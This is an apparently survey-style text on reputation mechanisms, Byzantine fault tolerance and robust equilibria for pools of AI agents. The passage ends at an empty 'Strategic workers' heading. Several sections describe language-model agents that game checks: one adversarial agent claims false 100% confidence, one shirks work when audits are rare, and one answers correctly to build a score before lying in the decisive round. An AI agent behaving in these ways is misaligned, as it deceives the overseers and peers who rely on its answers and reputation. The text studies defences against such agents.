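# Reputation mechanisms for pools of AI agents in which some members are strategic and others fail arbitrarily

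## Strategic, faithful and arbitrarily faulty members of an agent pool

A reputation mechanism records how the members of a group behave and uses the record to decide who gets work, whose answers count, and who is paid or penalized. Online marketplaces such as eBay keep such records on their sellers, and BOINC, the platform for volunteer-computing projects such as SETI@home, keeps them on volunteers' home computers. Groups of language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to work on a task and send messages to one another, raise the same problem of whom to believe. The pool is the set of agents from which a mechanism picks members for each task, and a member's reputation score is the number the mechanism computes from that member's past conduct.

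### Two uses of a reputation score

People relied on reputation long before computers. Jurca (2007), in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, describes an early eleventh-century letter from Khalluf ben Musa, a Jewish merchant in Palermo, to his partner in Alexandria. Each man sold goods for the other in a port where the other could not watch him. Khalluf complained that his goods had lain unsold for years and that he should have listened to what people said about this partner before joining him. He also explained that he had sold the partner's pepper for 133 in a bad market because he feared that holding it any longer would bring suspicion on him. New buyers arrived the night before the ships sailed, and Khalluf sold his own pepper for 140 to 142, but he put that sale into the partnership too.

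Both uses of a reputation appear in the letter. The gossip that Khalluf ignored was a prediction about how the partner would perform, which Jurca calls the signaling role. Khalluf's own fear of suspicion was an incentive, which Jurca calls the sanctioning role, because a trader who lost his good name lost his future business with the whole community.

Economists distinguish between sellers whose ability is hidden from buyers and sellers whose actions are hidden. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) illustrates the difference with a chef. If talent alone determines how good the meal is, diners learn about the chef's talent from past meals, and the chef's reputation is their belief about a fixed trait. If all chefs are equally talented but each can secretly buy cheap ingredients, reputation is instead what diners expect the chef to choose, and the chef buys fresh ingredients because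 diners would otherwise stay away. Real restaurants involve both hidden talent and hidden choices. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (Dellarocas, 2005) studies only hidden choices. Everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so the mechanism's objective is to make sellers exert high effort as often as possible.

Reputation can deter misbehavior only in members that respond to incentives, but it can predict the behavior of any member whose past resembles its future. For example, a few checks expose a home computer with a bad memory chip, but threatening to withhold payment doesn't fix the chip.

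Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, describe a mechanism that almost completely separates motivating workers from judging their reliability. A master process assigns tasks and occasionally audits the answers by computing the task itself. Audits and payments influence the workers who care about pay. Because other workers return wrong results whatever the pay, the master also keeps reputation scores, which it uses to choose whom to ask and how much weight to give each answer. Workers do not know that these scores exist, and the scores do not affect their pay for a task.

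Rules are incentive compatible when honest behaviour is a strategic member's best choice under them. In the simulations by Christoforou and colleagues, computing a task costs a worker 0.1 and an accepted answer earns 1, so honest work nets 0.9. A worker whom the master catches cheating earns nothing but pays no fine. If the master audits with probability p and accepts every unaudited answer, an invented answer earns 1 − p on average, so honest work pays better when p exceeds 0.1. The simulated workers gradually shift towards whichever choice has paid well so far, rather than calculating these averages. Auditing does not change the behaviour of a member that gives wrong answers for no gain, even at p = 1.

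### The types of member

The usual names for the three types come from *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005), which describes BAR-B, a service in which users back up one another's files. BAR stands for Byzantine (arbitrarily faulty), Altruistic (faithful) and Rational (strategic). Earlier work dealt with either faults or selfishness, but not both. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems treated every departure from the rules as a fault and assumed a cap on the number of faults, but no cap is believable in a service where every user may gain by cheating. Other models assumed that all users were selfish, so a single broken machine that did not act in its own interest could disrupt the system.

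A strategic member (the literature says "rational") does whatever benefits it most under the rules. For example, a strategic volunteer might invent a result when a check is unlikely and compute it when a check is likely. Aiyer and colleagues assume that the designer knows what such a member values, including the cost of its bandwidth and electricity.

A faithful, or "altruistic", member follows the rules even when breaking them would benefit it. Aiyer and colleagues mention Good Samaritans and the "seed nodes" of real systems, but their protocols do not rely on having any such members. Some faithful members are error-prone. They do the work as asked but sometimes get it wrong, as when a volunteer's computer overheats and flips a digit.

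An arbitrarily faulty ("Byzantine") member may do anything, including crash, lose or alter data, or send false messages. The designer has to allow for an adversary who coordinates all such members. A hacked server is the obvious example, but Aiyer and colleagues also include any member that pursues a goal unknown to the designer, such as harming other users, and any group of strategic members that collude. Even a perfectly rational agent with unexpected aims counts as Byzantine, because the label describes how little the designer may assume about a member.

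Aiyer and colleagues distinguish a stricter and a looser counterpart to incentive compatibility in this setting. Under the stricter standard, the system keeps its guarantees and every strategic member does best by following the protocol exactly. The looser standard lets strategic members take shortcuts, provided the shortcuts don't endanger the guarantees. Under both standards, the guarantees cover strategic and faithful members, whatever the arbitrarily faulty members do.

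Work on volunteer computing often uses a narrower type of faulty worker. Christoforou and colleagues divide workers into rational, altruistic and "malicious". Their malicious workers, more plainly called "always-wrong", return an incorrect result every time. They warn in a footnote that readers must not confuse this with Byzantine malice.

An always-wrong member is about the easiest kind for a reputation mechanism to catch, because every audit of its work lowers its score. Once the master has identified it, the member is useful on yes-or-no questions, since the master can reverse its answer. An arbitrarily faulty member can answer correctly for a hundred rounds, earn the same score as a faithful one, and then lie in the round where a lie does the most damage. A proof that a mechanism removes always-wrong members therefore does not show that it handles arbitrarily faulty ones, although papers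 may describe both results as tolerance of malicious members.

### How many faults a group can bear

A group can reach agreement only if it has few enough arbitrarily faulty members, even when no money or reputation is involved. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that if members exchange unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to withstand m faulty ones, so fewer than a third may be faulty.

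An example with three generals, one of them a traitor, shows why. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants then tell each other which order they received. Two loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and a loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second says he heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying about a loyal commander, or a treacherous commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. But by the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

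The problem can be solved with one traitor if there are four generals, a commander and three lieutenants. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then acts on the majority of the three reports he holds. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the two loyal lieutenants each hold two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. The impossibility for three generals extends to larger armies. No method lets 3m generals cope with m traitors, because three generals could then use it to solve their own case by each playing the part of m generals, and that case has no solution.

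Signatures remove the limit on the number of traitors. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, a lieutenant cannot misreport what the commander said, and Lamport and colleagues show that agreement is then possible for any number of generals and traitors. However, a signature proves only who sent a message, so members can agree on what each of them said and still make a wrong decision. To reach a correct decision, Lamport and colleagues rely on a majority vote, which a few traitors can swing only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split.

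Aiyer and colleagues assume nearly the same limit, at most (n − 2)/3 arbitrarily faulty members among n, and let all the others be strategic. They justify assuming a limit by having a trusted authority control who may join, as when a university's identity system ties each account to one student in a dormitory. This justification does not apply to a pool that anyone can enter under any number of names.

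### Where language-model agents fall

A language-model agent can give a wrong answer for several unrelated reasons. Its output varies from run to run, so the error may be bad luck. The problem may be too hard for the agent. Training may have damaged the agent, for instance through fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, or an adversary may control it. Another agent that reads the answer sees the same wrong text whatever the cause.

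*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent Byzantine if it passes unreliable information to its neighbours in at least one round, and distinguishes two kinds. A "faulty" Byzantine agent follows the protocol but produces wrong or noisy answers through internal error, limited capability or uncertainty. An "adversarial" one ignores the protocol and acts arbitrarily, for example by telling different neighbours different things. The reliable agents cannot tell the two kinds apart. In the terms used above, the faulty kind is error-prone and the adversarial kind is arbitrarily faulty. The paper does not list damage from training as a cause. Such damage fits neither kind well, because an agent may follow the protocol and still give answers that are wrong in a consistent and harmful direction.

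Their experiments show how small the observable difference between an adversary and a weak agent can be. In one, seven agents worked on competition mathematics problems. Four ran a stronger model, which solved about 80% of the problems on its own, and two ran a weaker one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which solved about a quarter. The seventh, the adversary, sent out answers from a weak model with a claimed confidence of 100%, and only that claim distinguished it from the two weak agents.

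Lee and colleagues call the faulty agents temporary Byzantine agents because a round of discussion may correct them. That is a good reason to keep the distinction, even though no peer can observe it, since a pool that throws out an error-prone agent loses a member that might be right next time. But counting weak agents as Byzantine uses up the fault allowance quickly. Three of the seven agents in this experiment are Byzantine by the definition, and the classical bound allows only two in a pool of seven. Lee and colleagues prove a different and more modest property than agreement: after filtering, each agent keeps at least one answer, and it rates none of the answers it keeps below the worst-rated answer from a reliable agent.

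Their scheme has no strategic members. An agent that skips the hard part of a task when checks are rare, but does it properly when they are frequent, would count as Byzantine in the first situation and reliable in the second. A designer has to vary the checks to find out whether a given language-model agent behaves this way, and so whether a penalty will improve it, because its answers in a single round will not show this.

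### A pool of nine

This example compares all the types in a single pool of nine agents. For each task, a master picks five agents, collects their answers and takes the majority. Christoforou and colleagues use these sizes in some of their simulations, but each of their pools contains at most two types.

| Number | Type | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Strategic | Do the work if that pays better than inventing an answer |
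| 2 | Faithful | Do the work and get it right |
| 1 | Error-prone | Does the work and sometimes gets it wrong |
| 1 | Always-wrong | Returns a wrong answer every time |
| 1 | Arbitrarily faulty | Anything, including right answers for as long as that suits an adversary |

If the agents had to reach agreement among themselves by unsigned messages, a pool of nine could tolerate two faulty members, but a group of five could tolerate only one. If the error-prone agent is not counted, this pool has two faulty members, the always-wrong agent and the arbitrarily faulty one. Of the 126 possible groups of five, 35 (28%) contain both. So a pool can be within its limit while more than a quarter of the groups that a master might draw from it exceed theirs. If the error-prone agent also counts as faulty, as it does for Lee and colleagues, the pool has three faulty members and exceeds its limit, and 75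 of the 126 groups contain at least two.

A trusted master that counts the votes needs only three right answers out of five. This example follows Christoforou and colleagues in assuming that all the wrong answers in a round are identical, which makes voting as hard as possible. It also assumes that the arbitrarily faulty agent lies whenever the master picks it. If the incentives favor cheating, the four strategic agents invent their answers, and the majority can be right only in groups that contain both faithful agents and the error-prone one. That is 15 groups out of 126, or 12%. If only the incentives change, so that they favor honest work, the majority can be wrong only in the 15 groups that contain all three unreliable agents, and a random group gets the right result at least 88% of the time.

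Prediction has to handle the remaining 12%. Once a few audits reveal the always-wrong agent, the master stops choosing it. As long as the strategic agents stay honest, no group then contains more than two agents that might be wrong. The arbitrarily faulty agent loses every vote in which it alone answers wrongly. But it can wait for a round in which the error-prone agent makes a mistake and one strategic agent cheats in the hope of not being audited, and then cast the third wrong vote. If it has answered every task correctly until that round, its score will equal those of the two faithful agents.

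## What an equilibrium still guarantees when some members are not rational

The designer of a mechanism for strategic members usually aims for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no member can do better by changing its plan while the others keep to theirs. This definition covers only a single member that deviates in order to gain, not groups that deviate together or a member that deviates and gains nothing.

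*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates the problem with n agents at a bargaining table. If they all stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 each and those who stay get 0. When everyone is staying, no agent or group gains by leaving, because each agent that leaves gets 1 instead of 2. But if even one agent leaves anyway, perhaps because its computer failed or it misunderstood the game, everyone who stayed gets 0. With many agents, at least one is likely to do so.

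### Resilience, immunity and robustness

In another of Halpern's games, each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, each gets 1. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who deviates alone gets 0, but any two players can double their payoffs by both switching to 1.

Let uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff when everyone follows the plan σ. Let uᵢ(K: τ) be player i's expected payoff when the players in a group K switch to a joint plan τ and everyone else keeps to σ.

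- The plan σ is *k-resilient* if, for every group K of at most k players and every τ, uᵢ(K: τ) ≤ uᵢ(σ) for at least one i in K. In words, no coalition of up to k players can deviate in a way that benefits all its members.
- The plan σ is *t-immune* if, for every group T of at most t players and every τ, uᵢ(T: τ) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every i outside T. In words, nothing that up to t players do can make anyone else worse off.
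- The plan σ is *(k,t)-robust* if it is both k-resilient and t-immune.

A Nash equilibrium is a (1,0)-robust plan. Staying at the bargaining table is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune. Halpern traces resilience to Robert Aumann's work in 1959, while immunity comes from a 2006 paper by Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern.

The t players need not be broken or hostile. Studies of the file-sharing network Gnutella found that almost 70% of users shared no files, and that the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of the responses. Sharing used bandwidth and carried a risk of lawsuits, so the generous hosts look irrational. Halpern suggests that they may just have enjoyed providing everyone else's music. A designer who doesn't know their motives has to count them among the t players.

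Halpern's summary treats resilience and immunity as separate requirements. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) gives a stricter condition on incentives. No coalition K of k strategic players may gain, however a set T of t faulty players misbehaves, even if the faulty players help the coalition. In symbols, uᵢ(K: φ, T: τ) ≤ uᵢ(T: τ) for at least one i in K.

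A vote among five workers shows why the difference matters. Suppose computing the answer costs a worker 0.1, inventing one costs nothing, and the master pays 1 to every worker whose answer matches the majority. If all five compute, each nets 0.9. Two workers who agree on an invented answer lose the vote and earn nothing, so honest computing is 2-resilient. Two faulty workers who send a wrong answer cannot reduce the pay of the other three, so it is also 2-immune. But if two strategic workers know what wrong answer a faulty worker will send, they can copy it and win the vote three to two. Each then earns 1 instead of 0.9. Honest computing meets the stricter condition only when k + t is at most 2, so each faulty worker reduces the number of colluders the vote can tolerate by one.

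Robustness also protects only the players' payoffs, and the master is not a player. Under the simple audit rule described earlier, a worker's pay does not depend on what the other workers do. If the master audits often enough, honest work pays best and is therefore robust for every k and t, but the always-wrong workers can fill the master's results with errors.

### Reaching the right outcome despite faults

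In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) requires the outcome to be right as well. He considers a planner who wants to choose an outcome that suits the players' preferences. The players know one another's preferences, but the planner does not. At most t of the n players are faulty (Eliaz calls this number k), and nobody knows which ones or what they will do. Faulty players are a much broader class than the commitment types of repeated-game theory, who take the same action every time.

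In Eliaz's example, each player sits alone in a room with a computer, and a planner emails everyone the rules of the game and a suggested action for each player. Up to t of the n players may miss the message or misunderstand it. The suggested actions form a fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if every player who understood the message does best by following the suggestion when the other non-faulty players follow theirs, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. With t = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With t = n − 1, each player's action must be a best choice against anything the others might do.

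This covers incentives only, so Eliaz adds two requirements about outcomes. When nobody is faulty, the equilibria must produce exactly the outcomes the planner considers appropriate. When up to t players depart from an equilibrium, the result must still be one of those outcomes. He proves that a planner can meet both requirements with at least three players and t < n/2 − 1, provided the planner's rule for choosing outcomes satisfies two conditions. The first, "no veto power", prevents a single player from blocking an outcome that everyone else likes best. The second is a fault-tolerant version of Eric Maskin's monotonicity condition for ordinary Nash equilibrium.

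The limit on t prevents one non-faulty player and all the faulty players from forming a majority together. It allows three faulty players out of nine and one out of five. Lamport and colleagues allow only two out of nine when the members exchange unsigned messages. At least part of the difference comes from the trusted planner, because every player reports to it and cannot tell different players different things.

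Eliaz's faulty players also include people who care about more than which outcome is chosen. In an Israeli election between Ehud Barak and Ariel Sharon, Israeli Arabs clearly preferred Barak, but they abstained to punish him for mistreating them, even though this helped Sharon. A planner who knew only how they ranked the two candidates would have wrongly expected them to vote for Barak.

### Replacing a trusted mediator by talk

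Eliaz's planner and the master who counts votes in a volunteer-computing project are both trustworthy. With a trusted mediator, the generals' problem from the previous section becomes trivial, because the commander tells the mediator his order and the mediator passes it on to everyone. A pool without a trusted centre has to get the same result through cheap talk, meaning messages that are not binding and do not directly affect anyone's payoff.

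*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) works out when cheap talk can implement a mediator. It starts from a (k,t)-robust equilibrium that players can reach with the mediator's help. Cheap talk counts as implementing the mediator if it is itself robust and leads to the same actions with the same probabilities, whatever private information the players hold. The table gives the paper's conditions for players whose messages arrive on a common schedule, and the last column applies each condition to a pool of nine with two faulty members.

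| What the players have | Condition | Precision | Largest coalition k when n = 9 and t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | n > 3k + 3t | Exact | 0 |
| Also a punishment strategy, and known payoffs | n > 2k + 3t | Exact | 1 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone | n > 2k + 2t | Within ε | 2 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | Within ε | 2 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | n > k + t | Within ε | 6 |

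"Within ε" means that a player can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory that records which cryptographic key belongs to which player.

If the players have only private channels, a strategic player uses up as much of the allowance as a malicious one, so nine players, two of them faulty, cannot in general withstand even one strategic player acting alone. A strategic player uses up less of the allowance if the group has a punishment strategy, a plan that leaves every player worse off than in the equilibrium as long as all but at most k + t players carry it out. At the bargaining table, leaving is such a plan, because nobody gets more than 1 when almost everyone leaves. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli mention another example, slashing, which is the confiscation of a misbehaving member's deposit.

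Threats deter only players who care about the outcome, so in the second row of the table the coefficient of k falls to 2 while that of t stays at 3. In one of their impossibility proofs, Abraham and colleagues treat the strategic player as a Byzantine one "that is afraid of being detected". They also prove that talk backed by a threat cannot always stop after a fixed number of rounds, because at some point the threat no longer deters players. An earlier three-player protocol that stopped after a fixed number of rounds therefore cannot work in general.

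These limits are tight, but each impossibility proof shows only that some equilibrium cannot be achieved, so a particular game may be easier than its row suggests. A directory of keys makes by far the largest difference. With it, nine players can withstand two faulty players and a coalition of six of the other seven. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the players then have to trust the directory instead of the mediator, but think people who want to collaborate may find this easier.

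Agents that communicate over the internet may not share a clock, and a player who waits for a message can't tell whether the sender is slow or silent. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) find that without a shared clock, the requirement for an exact result rises from n > 3k + 3t to n > 4k + 4t, though the lower bound is still enough if a small error is acceptable. Punishment still helps if each player can leave instructions, much like a will, for someone to carry out if the talk never ends, and an exact result then requires n > 3k + 4t.

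All of these results assume that a robust equilibrium exists when there is a mediator. In the bargaining game, a mediator wouldn't make staying any safer, because any agent could still leave.

### What BAR-B assumes about beliefs

Engineers have taken a different approach, which is to specify what strategic members believe about the faulty ones. BAR-B, the backup service that Aiyer and colleagues built, relies on four assumptions about strategic members:

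- They gain a lasting net benefit from taking part.
- They do not collude (the model counts colluders as Byzantine).
- If the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, they follow it.
- They expect the worst from faults. Each one assumes that the service contains the maximum number of Byzantine members, and that these will act in whatever way hurts it most.

Aiyer and colleagues justify the pessimism by arguing that reliable backup is worth far more to a user than the disk space and bandwidth it uses, so a sensible user won't accept any extra risk of losing it. They also assume that members follow the protocol when deviating would gain them nothing, since writing different software takes effort.

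The pessimistic belief makes the designer's job easier because following the protocol has to be a member's best choice only when that member expects the worst. The stricter form of (k,t)-robustness requires it to be the best choice however the faulty members behave. Aiyer and colleagues used the pessimistic belief to build a working prototype that backed up 100 MB to ten machines in under four minutes and guaranteed recovery after three of them failed. But the guarantee depends on members being this cautious, and a worker who earns 0.9 for a small task has much less reason to be cautious than someone whose only backup is at stake.

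### An optimal algorithm that strategic members undermine

An algorithm built to survive arbitrary faults may not survive a little selfishness without modification. *BAR Primer*, by Clement, Li and colleagues, shows this with a broadcast algorithm by Dolev and Strong that is optimal in the number of messages it uses. Players take turns as leader, and all non-faulty players should accept the same value from the leader even if up to f players are faulty.

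The leader signs a value and sends it to everyone. A player who receives a new value adds its own signature and passes the message on to everyone who hasn't yet signed it. After f + 1 rounds, a player accepts the value if it has seen exactly one, and otherwise declares the leader faulty.

Clement and colleagues assume that sending a message lowers the sender's payoff, and consider a "lazy" player that forwards the value only until, as far as it knows, f + 1 other players have it. At most f of those players can be faulty, so at least one is reliable and will pass the value on to the rest. If everyone else follows the algorithm, the broadcast still succeeds and the lazy player sends fewer messages. With 100 players, f = 2 and an honest leader, it sends 2 messages instead of 98. The original algorithm is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

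If all the non-faulty players are lazy, however, they may end up with different results. Suppose there are five players, two of whom are faulty and never pass anything on. The leader is honest but lazy, and sends its value to three of the other four: both faulty players and one honest player, Ann. Ann has to pass it on to two more players and chooses the two faulty ones, so the remaining honest player, Bob, never receives it. Ann accepts the value, while Bob declares the leader faulty. If lazy players choose their recipients at random, this happens in one in six broadcasts by an honest leader.

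Before this work, people had claimed that rational behaviour could break fault-tolerant protocols, but nobody had documented a case. The proof that the original algorithm is safe remains valid, but it assumes that every non-faulty player is faithful. Clement and colleagues then designed a new version, Just TRB, and proved that following it is an equilibrium for players who judge each plan by its worst case. Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, recommend a similar procedure for blockchains, in which the designer defines what the rational users want and then proves that none gains by deviating alone.

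BAR-B and Just TRB induce strategic members to behave exactly as faithful ones do, so a faithful member's willingness to do more goes unused. Martin (2007), in *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services*, proposes an equilibrium that uses this willingness. The designer writes a suggested protocol, which faithful members follow, and a set of permitted variants, the "rational envelope", from which strategic members may choose. The suggested protocol and the envelope form a BAR Equilibrium if, for any protocol a strategic member might consider, some variant in the envelope serves it at least as well. The designer must then prove that the system keeps its guarantees whichever variants the strategic members choose.

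Martin applies this to a broadcast protocol in which members report whether their machines are busy or idle. He assumes that work on an idle machine costs a tenth as much as on a busy one, so the protocol moves work from busy members to idle ones. Nobody can check these reports, so a strategic member may always claim to be busy, and the envelope allows for that lie. Faithful members report truthfully and take on extra work when idle, which lowers the total cost. The broadcast remains correct even with no faithful members, provided the system has at least f + 3 members.

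### When immunity asks too much

Yu (2018), in *Does Nash Envy Immunity?*, proves that every finite two-player game has an immune pair of plans, meaning that neither player can hurt the other by deviating, but that this pair need not be a Nash equilibrium. In one of Yu's games, two friends each choose between a movie and shopping. They get 4 each if both go to the movie and nothing if both go shopping. If they split up, the one at the movie gets 1 and the one shopping gets 3. The only equilibrium is for both to go to the movie, where either friend can cut the other's payoff from 4 to 1 by going shopping instead. The only immune pair of plans is for both to go shopping, where each already gets the lowest payoff in the game and so cannot be made worse off.

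A robust equilibrium may still give agents low payoffs. An agent that leaves the bargaining table gets 1 whatever the others do, while a coalition that stays gets nothing if anyone else leaves. Everyone leaving is therefore (k,t)-robust whenever k + t < n, but each agent gets half of what it would if everyone stayed.

Computational difficulty is a weaker objection to immunity. Yu shows that finding an immune pair of plans in a two-player game is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. But checking whether a game has an equilibrium that is also immune takes polynomial time.

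One way to relax the requirement is to let faulty players do a little harm. A plan is (ε,t)-immune if t players cannot lower anyone else's expected payoff by more than ε. *Fault tolerance in large games* (Gradwohl and Reingold, 2014) shows that certain large games are naturally fault tolerant in roughly this sense. Its results cover games in which one player's action has little effect on another's payoff, and "anonymous" games, in which payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) also uses anonymity to simplify the analysis, since only the number of players who fail matters.

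Having many players is not enough protection, though. The bargaining table is an anonymous game, and staying becomes more fragile as the table grows. The designer of an anonymous game still has to pick the right equilibrium, which at this table is for everyone to leave. A large pool also doesn't necessarily make a large game. If a master draws five workers from a pool of ten thousand and takes a majority vote, three wrong answers still decide the result.

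Designers can also restrict what faulty members can do. A member with a crash fault follows the protocol until it stops, and never lies. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) describes a simple agreement protocol for soldiers, at most t of whom may crash. Each soldier tells the others whether he prefers to attack, and in later rounds everyone repeats everything he has heard. After t + 1 rounds, a soldier attacks if he has heard of anyone who preferred to attack. News that first reaches a soldier in the last round has passed through t + 1 different soldiers, so at least one of them was working and told everybody. A single liar could defeat this protocol by inventing such a report in the last round and telling only one soldier.

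Strategic members take away much of this advantage. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli study crash faults together with strategic players who prefer disagreement, as blockchain users might if it lets them spend the same coins twice. Message delays have a limit, but its value is unknown. Without strategic players, ordinary crash-tolerant protocols work under these conditions as long as fewer than half the players crash, so nine players can survive four crashes. With k strategic players and up to t crashes among n players, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that agreement is impossible in general when k + 2t ≥ n, unless the protocol can reward a coalition member for betraying the coalition, which they call baiting. Without baiting, a nine-player protocol that allows for four crashes cannot tolerate even one strategic player. If it allows for only three crashes, the result does not rule out tolerating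 two strategic players.

They also show that a protocol that tolerates one Byzantine player can instead tolerate one strategic player and one crashed player. A member that times out or loses its connection counts as crashed, but one that returns wrong answers does not.

When sending messages reduces the sender's utility, exact robustness is almost unattainable. Clement and colleagues cite an earlier proof that only trivial fault-tolerant systems can then be (k,t)-robust. Robustness requires that a strategic member want to follow the plan whatever the faulty members do, even if they do nothing wrong. In that case, the extra messages that guard against faults don't benefit their sender, who does better by leaving them out. BAR-B avoids this problem by assuming that members always expect the worst, and so expect the extra messages to matter.

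Members can estimate how often faults happen instead of assuming the worst or assuming that nothing will go wrong. Suppose that each agent at the bargaining table leaves by accident with probability q, independently of the others. An agent who plans to stay gets 2 if the other n − 1 all stay and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. An agent who leaves gets 1 for certain. With nine agents, staying is the better choice if q is below about 8.3%. With a hundred, q has to be below about 0.7%. Members can estimate q from past behaviour when departures are accidental, but an adversary may stay while its record is being compiled and leave afterwards.

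## Choosing workers from a pool by reputation and occasional audits

In master-worker computing, a central master sends tasks over the internet to workers it cannot watch, then decides which result to accept based on their replies. One such system, BOINC, has a few hundred thousand active computers. Sending every task to all of them would waste nearly all of the work, but a few workers chosen at random could all be ones that always return wrong results. The mechanism by Christoforou and colleagues, outlined in the opening section, therefore ranks workers by their records and uses only the best.

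### One round of the mechanism

The pool has N workers, and the master uses n of them for each task. For each worker, the master keeps a responsiveness score, which is roughly the share of requests the worker answered in time, and a truthfulness score, which depends on audits. Each round has five steps:

1. The master multiplies each worker's two scores, picks the n workers with the highest products, and sends them the task. It breaks ties at random.
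2. It waits for a fixed time, collects the replies and updates the responsiveness scores.
3. With probability p, it audits the replies, pays the workers who were right and updates the truthfulness scores.
4. If it does not audit, it adds up the truthfulness scores behind each answer, accepts the answer with the largest total and pays the workers who gave it.
5. After an audit, it adjusts p for the next round.

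The adjustment depends on how much weight the wrong answers carried. Let F be the total truthfulness score of the workers caught with a wrong answer, and let R be the total for everyone who replied. The new audit probability is

p + α(F/R − τ),

except that the master never lets it fall below a floor or rise above 1. The tolerance τ is the share of weight that cheaters may hold before audits become more frequent, and α sets the size of the steps.

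In the simulations, α is 0.1, τ is 0.5 and the floor is 0.01, so an audit that finds no wrong answers usually lowers p by 0.05. Starting from 0.5, p reaches the floor after ten such audits, which take about 59 rounds on average because audits become rarer as p falls. If every score is zero, F/R is undefined, and the master raises p by α.

### Three truthfulness scores

Christoforou and colleagues compare three formulas. Let a be the number of a worker's replies that the master has audited, and c the number of those that were right.

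- *LINEAR* is (c + 1)/(a + 1).
- *EXPONENTIAL* is ε raised to the power a − c, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The simulations use 0.5, so each caught error halves the score, and nothing raises it again.
- *BOINC* is 0 until the worker has passed ten audits in a row. After that it is 1 − 1/s, where s is the length of the current run. One caught error sends it back to 0.

The third score imitates a rule that the BOINC platform uses to save work, although the real rule involves no audits. Without the rule, two computers run each job, and the server accepts the result if they agree. *SETI@home* (2025) reports that this duplication took up half the project's computing power. It therefore gradually exempted computers that had returned several verified results in a row, but still sent them an occasional duplicate. A computer that failed one of these checks lost its exemption until it had returned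 a number of valid results. *BOINC* (2019) describes the general version, in which the server keeps a separate count for each combination of computer and program version, because some machines are reliable on their main processor but not on their graphics card.

Agreement between two workers is weaker evidence than an audit. If a job nearly always has the same answer, as when testing whether large numbers are prime, a cheater can return that answer without doing the work and will usually agree with an honest partner. BOINC addresses this by having the program output extra values that depend on intermediate steps.

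### When the master always gets the right result

The mechanism aims for *eventual correctness*, meaning that after some finite number of rounds, the master gets the right result in every round with probability 1 while auditing only at the minimum rate.

Christoforou and colleagues first establish two necessary conditions. If the pool contains at least n always-wrong workers, the master must be able to change its selection. Otherwise it might draw n of them in the first round, have to keep them, and accept a wrong result whenever it does not audit. The pool also needs at least one worker that is always available and not always-wrong. Without one, there is always some chance that the master receives only wrong replies, or none, in a round it does not audit.

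The second condition is hard to meet. Christoforou and colleagues cite measurements in which only about 5% of BOINC's computers were available more than 80% of the time, and half were available less than 40%. But failing to meet the condition need not do much harm. If five faithful workers are each available 80% of the time, all five are missing in about 3 rounds out of 10,000, and the master could resend the task.

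The first positive result (Theorem 3) covers pools of faithful and always-wrong workers. If at least one faithful worker is always available, both LINEAR and EXPONENTIAL achieve eventual correctness. That worker's two scores stay at 1. The master keeps auditing any always-wrong worker it keeps choosing, because p never falls below the floor, so that worker's truthfulness score eventually drops below 1/n. A group of n that includes the faithful worker contains at most n − 1 always-wrong ones, so their scores then add up to less than 1, and the faithful worker outweighs them all even if no other faithful worker replies.

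The BOINC score achieves eventual correctness if and only if a further condition holds, that fewer than n of the faithful workers are sometimes unavailable (Theorem 4). All workers start at 0, and the master chooses among them at random until some have passed ten audits. Those workers outrank everyone still at 0, so the master keeps choosing them. Once n workers have positive scores, no other worker ever gets a task. If all n are sometimes offline, at some point they will all be offline at once.

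As a result, replacing faithful workers with always-wrong ones can, paradoxically, give a pool a guarantee of eventual correctness that it lacked. Suppose the master chooses five workers from a pool of nine, in which one faithful worker is always available and the other eight are available half the time. If the eight are also faithful, the BOINC score cannot guarantee eventual correctness, because the first five workers to earn a positive score may all come from the eight. The master would then receive no reply in one round out of 32. If the eight are always-wrong, none of them ever earns a positive score, so the one faithful worker stays in the group and the guarantee holds.

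The failure is unlikely in a pool like this one. The always-available worker collects audited answers twice as fast as the others, so it will almost always be among the first five to pass ten audits. It kept its place in every simulation Christoforou and colleagues ran of this pool.

### Strategic workers

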